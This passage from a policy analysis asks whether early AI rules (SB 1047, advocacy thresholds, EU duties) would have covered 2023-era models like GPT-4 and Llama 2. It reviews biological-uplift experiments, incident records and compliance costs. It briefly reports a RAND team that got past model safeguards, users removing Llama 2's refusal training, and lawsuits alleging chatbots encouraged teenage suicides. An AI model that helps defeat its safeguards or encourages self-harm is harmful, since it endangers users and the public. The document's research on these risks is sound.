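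According to 1a3orn, the top tier's requirements included continuous monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model after release. Meta could not have monitored or withdrawn copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers, so The Future Society's rules would have had the effect of a ban even without mentioning one.

The Center for AI Policy changed its position the most, and did so publicly. When it announced its launch, it said it wanted a federal authority to license frontier AI development and was confident that its proposals would "not impede the vast majority of AI developers" (Center for AI Policy, 2023). Readers pointed out that its definition of frontier AI included any model that scored 70 percent on MMLU or had been trained on a trillion tokens.

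The organisation said it had deliberately set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9 percent. It saw little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2. But the token test would still have covered Llama 2, because Meta had trained it on twice the limit. One critic listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder as models that the test would cover. Another noted that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 percent on MMLU.

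In the same discussion, the Center for AI Policy wrote that probably "none of the current models are capable of catastrophe", but it wanted a definition broad enough to give the licensing authority power over any model that might be. In this case, the rule's advocates expected it to cover harmless models and accepted this to avoid missing a dangerous one.

Another participant explained why a threshold that lasts has to start low. If a model became dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods, and better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, the same capability would take about a thousandth as much, or 10²⁴ FLOP, after ten years. A threshold low enough for 2033 would therefore cover many harmless models in 2023. The participant preferred to start with a higher threshold and lower it every year.

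The Center for AI Policy gave way on several points. It dropped the token test for the time being, promised to exempt open models that were already released, and said it would move towards a tiered system that required only reporting in the lower tiers. Its formal advice to the government that October, *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), was less specific. It proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing or deploying "a new frontier AI model", but did not say how large such a model would be.

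By January 2024, according to 1a3orn, the organisation was proposing to forbid the open release of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or scoring above 85 percent on MMLU. This would have allowed the release of Llama 2 but not of the largest Falcon model, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also have forbidden publishing the weights of a model as good as GPT-4, which 1a3orn thought someone was reasonably likely to do that year.

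The organisation published a full model bill in April 2024. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), a section-by-section commentary, explains that the bill would initially have placed no duties on models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold Llama 2 70B fell just below. Developers of models above the threshold would have had to register their training plans and test the models every month. "High-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The bill also included a grandfather clause for existing systems.

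In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) concluded that the model bill would have required Meta to register the model and run basic tests, but not to submit a full licence application, which was required from 10²⁶ FLOP. That reading is somewhat generous to Meta, because the bill's definition of "high-concern" also included systems at or very near the frontier. Even so, in less than a year the Center had moved from a definition that covered Llama 2 to one under which a far larger open model needed no licence.

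The shorter entries in 1a3orn's inventory include PauseAI, a campaign group that wanted training runs above a certain size to require approval and gave 1 billion parameters as an example. That threshold would have covered the full version of GPT-2, from 2019. StopAI wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, whether or not it was open. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called for government action to prevent the release of Llama 2. The head of another group, SaferAI, accepted open release of models up to about the level of the first Llama.

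1a3orn's central claim is correct. Some organisations did propose rules that would have prevented Meta from publishing Llama 2, or would have put the model under a regulator. 1a3orn interprets duties that no open-weight developer could meet as a "ban", which is a reasonable reading of the proposals from the Center for AI Safety and The Future Society.

The inventory is a poor guide to the opinions of AI safety groups in general, and 1a3orn acknowledged that not all of them wanted such rules. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that most have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that the few whose policies are incompatible with open weights regard their loss as collateral damage. That may well describe those groups' motives, but Llama 2's users would still have lost access to the model.

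### SB 1047's changing definition

SB 1047 would have covered no model from 2023. GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the compute in the bill's threshold, and Gemini Ultra with about half. Critics had more reason to worry about later and smaller models, because an early version of the bill had a second test for coverage.

The California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on the usual benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

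The second condition allowed for better algorithms, but it fixed the standard at the 2024 level, so the compute needed to meet it would keep falling. If that amount halved every year, a model trained in 2028 would meet the standard with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what was used to train GPT-4. Opponents pointed out that a startup with an efficient method could stay far below 10²⁶ operations and still have to comply, although Wiener had said he was targeting large, well-funded developers.

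The standard was also vague. No company had released a model known to have taken 10²⁶ operations to train, so nobody could say how well one would perform. And it was unclear whether a developer should compare its model with the best or the worst such model of 2024.

The April text did offer a limited duty exemption. A developer could claim it by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. One way to qualify was to show that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than another model that was either already exempt or both outside the bill and plainly harmless.

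This would have helped companies well behind the leaders once someone else had obtained an exemption for a strong model. It would have helped open-weight developers less, since they also had to account for what other people might do to the model after release. Even this version of the bill would not have applied to the 2023-era models, because its duties began before training and those models were already finished.

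By the time the California Legislature passed the bill in August, it had removed the performance clause and added a $100 million cost condition to the 10²⁶ threshold. The final text required developers to calculate that cost from average cloud prices when training began.

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, which is above the $100 million threshold, so the bill applies. If the price falls to $1.40 an hour, the same run costs about $97 million and the bill no longer applies. As technology improved, the April text would have covered ever cheaper models, whereas the final text would have exempted them. Under the final text, a startup could be sure it was exempt if its training run cost less than $100 million, but a dangerous model trained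 for less than that would be exempt too.

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article published by Ng's DeepLearning.AI, warned that the regulator could change the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will, until even small teams had to hire auditors. The bill as passed covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, which protected small teams wherever the regulator set the compute threshold.

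The first model publicly estimated to exceed 10²⁶ operations in training was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released later that month, probably exceeded 10²⁶ too. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 if Newsom had signed it.

The premise that early rules would have covered the models of 2023 is therefore true of several advocacy proposals from that year, and of the EU's upper tier in the case of GPT-4. SB 1047, the bill critics attack most often, would not have covered those models. To show that it would have been wasted effort, critics would have to argue from the record of Grok 3 and later models.

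## Did the models of 2023 prove harmless?

SB 1047 would not have covered GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, but its definition of critical harm is a good measure of the catastrophes lawmakers feared. No publicly documented event involving any of the three models comes close to meeting that definition. This does not show that the models were harmless. AI did hurt people in these years, but it is harder to establish how much of that harm came from these three models.

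### Looking for a critical harm

An event counts only if the harm was large enough and the model contributed enough to it. The model's contribution is much harder to check than the size of the harm.

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States. The attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, more than $2 billion, over four times the bill's $500 million threshold. But UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details to enter a portal without multi-factor authentication. There is no public evidence that a language model gave them instructions.

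OpenAI's own monitoring provides direct evidence that hackers used its models. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models to translate documents, look up public information, fix code and draft phishing messages. OpenAI said that GPT-4 offered such users only limited help beyond what they could get from tools without AI. The company had an interest in saying so, but unlike outsiders, it could read the conversations. The misuse was real, but it fell far short of a critical harm.

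The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, again largely from the companies' own analyses. But it lists this among developments since January 2025, when attackers could choose models newer than those of 2023.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March of that year, knew of no reported case of biological misuse involving AI. More than two years later, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still described the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, with "limited real-world exposure".

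Incident databases offer a broader check. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm from AI, and a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort them. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, counted 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker on 10 June 2026. The incidents involve all kinds of automated systems, not only language models. The largest groups are malicious actors (567 incidents), safety failures (314), and discrimination or toxic content (243). The tracker records each system's alleged developer, but Giudici and colleagues mention no field for the model's version, so readers can't simply filter the list for GPT-4.

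The severity scores are also insufficient on their own. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harms from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), but a 5 is not equivalent to a critical harm in SB 1047. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human reader's. In a pilot described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers who rated ten incidents also agreed poorly with each other on severity. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

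Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports contain only a fraction of all AI harms, and that they favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. These weaknesses matter less for catastrophes than for smaller harms. Journalists would certainly report an attack with mass casualties, though they might not learn that a model had helped.

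### Two tests of help with biological weapons

In early 2024, researchers published two experiments that measured uplift directly, by comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Experiments like these are a better way to find out whether a model could contribute to an attack than waiting for one to happen.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran the first for RAND, an American research institute, with models available in the summer of 2023. They asked teams of three to play attackers and plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Mouton and colleagues did not identify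 the models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the twelve plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan needed to do well on both to get a high combined score. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of about 2.37. A simple average would have given it 2.88.

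Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. No plan reached 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" band begins.

RAND also added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Based on its chat logs and interviews, this team seems to have got its biology mainly from careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. Its plan also didn't go through the experts' final joint review, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

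OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders did not know who had used the model.

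The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing and was never released to the public. The students used the standard version. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail the answers contained, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, but did not save either group time.

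| Comparison | Size of groups (with model, without) | Average difference with a model | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, both models together | 8 and 4 teams | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | No (p = 0.64) |
| RAND, LLM A | 4 and 4 teams | +0.12 | No (p = 0.87) |
| RAND, LLM B | 4 and 4 teams | −0.56 | No (p = 0.25) |
| OpenAI, biologists' accuracy | 25 and 25 people | +0.88 on a 10-point scale | Not after correction |
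| OpenAI, students' accuracy | 25 and 25 people | +0.25 | Not after correction |

### What "not statistically significant" means here

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5 percent. A higher p-value means that chance could plausibly account for the difference, though the model may still have had an effect. With few participants, chance can account for quite large differences.

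RAND's published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large improvement, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have raised the average plan's score only to about 4.3, which is "problematic" on RAND's scale. But the best plan matters more than the average, since an attacker needs only one good plan, and a study of twelve teams provides little evidence about how a model would affect the best plan out of a thousand.

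OpenAI's result is more contentious because it depends on a statistical correction. Someone who runs ten independent tests at the 5 percent level has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, reduces this risk by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, so with ten tests each would need a p-value below 0.5 percent. The correction also makes researchers miss more real effects. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

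Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, argued that the correction was a mistake. He said it is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. He noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks than those without it, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a coin toss. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, the level OpenAI treated as a cause for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

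Marcus is right about the correction, but these last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. The same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include better biologists would tend to do better on several of them, and the results are not independent. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable to it as the four against one about 17 percent of the time.

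Judging by OpenAI's data, GPT-4 without refusals probably helped trained biologists somewhat. OpenAI itself said that access "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also warned that conventional statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm. Critics who cite the experiment as proof that GPT-4 gave no help claim more than OpenAI did.

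It is less clear that this help would have mattered to an attacker. Both experiments tested planning and research, not laboratory work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information its participants could find with an ordinary search. SB 1047 had an exclusion for publicly available information, so some of GPT-4's help might not have counted under the bill even if an attack had followed.

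Flaws in OpenAI's study could have hidden a larger effect. Participants could not use GPT-4's browsing or data-analysis tools, and graders gave no credit for later steps to anyone who missed an early one. Walsh pointed out that someone who made a single early mistake could therefore score much the same as someone who knew nothing. The results also cover only one generation of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with later models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

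### Fraud, sexual deepfakes and deaths

ASIS International's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* quotes the 2026 safety report as saying that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm", and that further risks "have not yet materialized". A list of scams and deaths can count against the word "harmless", which critics often use, but it doesn't answer the claim that there was no catastrophe. Its relevance also depends on which model was involved in each case and whether a rule aimed at catastrophe would have done anything about it.

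Fraud is among the most common harms in the record. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 produced text, not video or voices, so much of the best-known AI fraud of the period did not come from them. In early 2024, for example, an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. That loss was a twentieth of the bill's $500 million threshold.

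Criminals could have used the 2023-era models to write phishing emails or keep up a conversation with a victim, and some probably did. Nobody can measure the resulting losses, because the text of a scam rarely shows whether a model wrote it, or which one. Even if the losses exceeded $500 million, they would not fit SB 1047's definition of critical harm well. Its cyberattack clause concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, rather than thousands of separate thefts from individuals.

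The model is easier to rule out as the cause of sexual deepfakes, because people make them with image generators, which are a different technology. They often use "nudify" apps, which undress a person in a photograph. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* cites a finding that 19 of 20 popular nudify apps specialise in images of women. The harm to victims is serious and now common, but SB 1047's rules on weapons, infrastructure and runaway systems would not have covered it.

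Deaths are the gravest harm that people have linked to chatbots. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The app ran on the company's own models. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Their complaint concerned GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Neither case is about GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, although the Florida boy had begun using Character.AI in 2023. Both lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths, which is hard to establish when a person was already in distress.

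Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024, both suicides. For 2025 they estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations, which is not a count of deaths. Nearly all of these come from entries that each describe many conversations, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 described individual people.

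SB 1047 would have done little about any of this. Developers would have had to report an incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and a single suicide would not have qualified. Later laws have the same gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, limit mandatory reports to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

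These harms therefore do little to support either side of the argument about early rules. Supporters of SB 1047 can't cite a teenager's death as the sort of thing it would have prevented. Critics can admit that chatbots have hurt people and still maintain that the catastrophe rules were unnecessary, but they can't also call the models harmless.

### Why no catastrophe followed

The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the models' safeguards worked, that the models were not capable enough to be much help in causing one, or that few people tried. If safeguards prevented a disaster, that is a reason to require them.

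OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all trained their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but Llama 2's users could remove that training. If refusals had been the main thing preventing attackers from causing a catastrophe, Llama 2 should have been the first model used to cause one. More than three years after its release, no such case is publicly known.

The comparison is imperfect because Llama 2 was also much weaker than GPT-4. Llama 2 circulated without effective safeguards and caused no known disaster, but that doesn't show what would have happened if GPT-4 had circulated the same way, since OpenAI never released its weights. Marcus wrote in early 2024 that nobody yet knew whether an open model without guardrails would be more useful to bad actors than a commercial model with them.

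OpenAI's experiment comes closer to answering the question for GPT-4. Its biologists used a version with refusals largely removed and had the expertise to use its answers, yet they gained less than one point out of ten. The students, who used the standard version, gained even less. Refusals may explain part of that difference, since they appeared in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the biologists'. But the groups also differed in training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

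In RAND's study, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team found the model "hard to even use as a research assistant". Its score therefore probably understates what it could have done for someone who got past the refusals. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, and one team using it said the safeguards were easy to get around. The LLM B teams did slightly worse than the teams with no model. They had to check the model's answers for errors and sometimes needed several attempts to get an answer.

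Limited capability explains the absence of a disaster better than safeguards do. The answers people got through the research version of GPT-4, or by getting past LLM B's safeguards, improved their work only modestly or not at all. Safeguards may well have discouraged casual misuse, and they slowed some of RAND's teams, but there is little sign that they prevented a disaster.

Some evidence also supports the third explanation, at least for biology. Mouton and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The biological attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. Because biological attacks remained very rare even though dangerous information was available throughout the internet era, OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was the more likely obstacle.

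Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper on models from 2024, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for practical expertise as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is a reason to doubt that the need for laboratory skill offers permanent protection, but it does not show that the weaker models of 2023 could have supplied that skill.

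If the models of 2023 caused no catastrophe because their capabilities were limited, critics are right that mandatory safeguards on GPT-4 or Llama 2 would probably not have averted one. But that explanation gives no reason to think more capable models will be harmless, and it weakens the argument that the lack of a catastrophe so far proves open release is safe in general.

### What the record could be missing

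The evidence is weakest on misuse that nobody noticed. OpenAI could identify state-linked hackers because they had accounts and their conversations passed through its servers. Someone running Llama 2 on their own computer leaves no such record. There are fewer known cases of serious misuse of open-weight models partly because nobody can see them, so comparing case counts would understate the misuse of Llama 2.

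Investigators can also miss a model's role in an event they know about. After a cyberattack, they look for the malicious code and how the attacker got in, but they may never learn whether the attacker asked a chatbot for help writing the code. The 2023-era models could have contributed undetected to some ordinary crimes, and perhaps to some serious ones. They are much less likely to have been decisive in a catastrophe without anyone finding out, because a catastrophe would be hard to hide and investigators would have strong reasons to reconstruct how it happened.

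Finally, a developer can end a closed model's record by withdrawing the model, but it can't recall the copies of an open one. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, while people who kept copies of Llama 2 can still connect them to tools that did not exist in 2023. Llama 2 could therefore still contribute to a catastrophe in principle, though anyone planning one would have little reason to choose it, since the weights of the far stronger Llama 3.1 are also public.

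## What would the rules have cost, and would the money have bought nothing?

The critics' argument also depends on the claim that the rules would have had real costs. Few people have estimated those costs, and most who did were campaigning for or against the rules. The costs would also vary enormously with the kind of rule. A reporting duty might take a few months of one employee's time, whereas a pause would stop a company's main project.

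The table shows how each kind of rule would have affected two developers if it had applied to them. One sells access to a model like GPT-4 through its own servers, and the other publishes the weights of a model like Llama 2.

| Kind of rule | Developer of a GPT-4-class model | Developer of a Llama 2-class open model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Tell the government about large training runs, security and test results | The same |
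| Safety plan with audits | Write and follow a plan, secure the weights, test before release, hire an outside auditor | The same, and take care over what other people might do with modified copies |
| Licensing | Submit test results and wait for permission to train or release | The same, but an official would have to approve a release that nobody could undo |
| Bar on open weights | Nothing | Keep the weights private |
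| Six-month pause | Stop training anything more powerful, but go on selling the existing model | Nothing, unless its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4 |

### The compliance bill

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for Biden's reporting duty (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have emailed the department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

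In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage in a California cost study that Rinehart cites, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, or about $100,000.

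Trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The highest figure Rinehart found was $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. It came from the head of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency and was very unlikely to ever train a model that large. Even that figure is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

The most detailed cost estimate for a safety plan with outside checks is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society was campaigning for binding rules and used its results to argue for stricter ones. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which required testing with independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco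 salaries would spend three months on testing, and that testing would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Cost per model | 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | about €507,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.82 million | about €1.03 million | about €1.41 million |
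| Share of total investment, as published | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

SB 1047's duties would have begun at about the level of a training run that used 10²⁶ operations and cost $100 million. The estimate of €1.41 million was about $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 1.5 percent of the cost of such a run. If the true figure is five times as high, the share rises to nearly 8 percent.

The Future Society published a much smaller share, 0.07 percent, because it divided the cost by an investment of almost €2 billion. That sum covers all the chips and other hardware, plus a year of staff pay. A company can use the same chips for many models, so the cost of the training run is the fairer comparison.

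The estimate also leaves out SB 1047's requirements for protection against theft, the ability to shut a model down, and a yearly audit. It counts only the work that the European draft would have added to what companies were already doing, and it is presented as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. No good public estimate exists of what the three omitted requirements would have cost. Security could well have been the most expensive, since protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service is much harder than writing a plan.

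The same costs would be proportionally larger for a model like Llama 2. At the chip prices used earlier to explain SB 1047's cost threshold, the final training run of Llama 2 70B would cost about $1.2 million. Compliance at €0.82 million, or $0.9 million, would add about three-quarters to that. Meta used older, slower chips, so its actual run cost more and compliance would have added a smaller share. Meta could have afforded it, but a university group or a small company might have given up.

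### Where no good estimate exists

Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of what licensing, a ban on open weights or a pause would have cost, although these are the rules critics objected to most.

Under licensing, the paperwork might cost about as much as a safety plan, and most of the burden would come from waiting. OpenAI spent roughly six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A government review during that testing might have added little delay, but a review that began afterward would have delayed the release by its full length. No government set up a licensing agency, so any figure for the delay would be a guess.

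The Future Society estimated that GPT-4's chips and other hardware cost about €413 million and a year's staff €41 million. These figures give a rough ceiling on the direct cost of a six-month pause. If the hardware lasts five years, six months of it is worth about €41 million, and six months of staff adds €21 million. A developer that left everything idle would therefore lose about €62 million, some 60 times the estimated cost of complying with the European draft.

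Companies would not have left everything idle. They could have used the chips to serve existing customers and moved the staff to other work, including safety research. But the calculation also leaves out the larger loss, which is whatever the delayed models would have earned the companies and done for users.

### Open models and competition

Meta would have spent almost nothing to comply with a ban on open weights. The ban would have hurt people who use open models because they can't afford to train their own, want to study how a model works, or need to run one on their own computers.

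SB 1047 might have discouraged open release, though it did not prohibit it. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, explains how. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor versions derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta could hardly give that assurance for copies other people had modified, so a cautious lawyer might have told the company not to publish the weights. Lee also doubted that a court would let Meta argue that its model did more to defend against cyberattacks than to enable them.

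Lee feared a two-tier market, with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which also publish or host open models, compared the bill to asking the maker of a word processor for an assurance that nobody would use it to write a ransom note.

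The legislature later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which a developer can meet without guaranteeing the result. That weakened the objection but did not remove it, because a court might still have found it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model. SB 1047 could have deterred only the release of models trained with over twice the compute of Llama 3.1. The stricter proposals from 2023 would also have deprived the public of the research and products that people built on Llama 2, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of their value.

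Smaller developers had a separate worry about competition. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called the bill a "regressive tax" that large companies could afford and small ones could not. Midha is a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The Future Society was on the other side of the debate, but its figures support the general point. Compliance takes a share of total investment about 19 times larger at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10²⁶. The criticism is much weaker when applied to SB 1047, because the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Midha replied that nobody knew whether costs such as salaries, data or failed runs counted towards the $100 million. The final text settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing.

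### Does government ever give power back?

Clark warned of a harm that would not appear in any budget. He wrote that "policy is a ratchet", so whatever power a government receives today is the least it will have in future. As a cautionary example, he cited the "apparent chilling effect on reactor construction" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. If he is right, a rule written for harmless models would keep doing damage long after everyone agreed that the models were harmless.

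The nuclear example supports a narrower claim. The commission has kept its licensing power for half a century, and American utilities started very few reactors in that time. But construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so the regulator was only one of several causes. In 2024 Congress also passed a law telling the commission to license reactors more efficiently, which shows that a legislature can loosen regulation, though it took decades.

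Biden's reporting duty for frontier AI is a plainer counterexample, since it lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded the order behind it. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but a statute is much harder to repeal once it has created an agency with staff and companies have adapted to it. Clark's warning therefore applies mainly to licensing, and much less to a duty to report.

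The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in its analysis of SB 1047 that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. The bill's drafters had allowed for this by letting regulators change the threshold from 2027. Mozilla wanted the bill to require regulators to relax the rules as models proved safe. Clark questions whether an agency would ever choose to shrink its own job, and the power to raise the threshold does not settle that.

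### The reply that the duties were light

Supporters of SB 1047 said critics had greatly exaggerated its cost. Wiener called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill" (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly committee, which backed the bill, said its requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* added that developers would design the details of their own safety plans.

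The most useful testimony came from Anthropic, which would have had to comply. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill probably presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and noted that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted similar safety plans. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but was not certain. It still worried about how the state would run the audits, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and the short deadline for reporting incidents.

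Anthropic had an interest too, because a law that copied its existing practice would cost it little and might cost its competitors more. But it had lobbied to weaken the original bill, so it did not support regulation uncritically.

The supporters' reply creates a difficulty for them, because if the companies were already doing what the bill required, compliance would have been cheap but would have changed little. Anthropic answered that some developers had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its plan or its test results. On this view, the bill would have improved safety most at the companies that had promised least, which would also have faced the highest costs.

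### What the laws in force have demanded

SB 53 and the EU's duties provide some real experience of regulation, though both are milder than SB 1047. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to the California Senate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis says the bill sets no particular safety standard. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and report incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers only about five to eight companies.

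There is still no good figure for what frontier AI companies spend on complying with these rules. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 counts costs to the state, such as the cost of handling whistleblower complaints, and describes them as unknown but potentially significant. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share core priorities with rules abroad, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work but still has to track the differences.

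There seems to be no documented case of a company withdrawing or delaying a model because of SB 53. The 2026 suspension of an Anthropic model came from the federal administration, not California. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a model that handled images as well as text from Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its reported concern was data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to know their cost.

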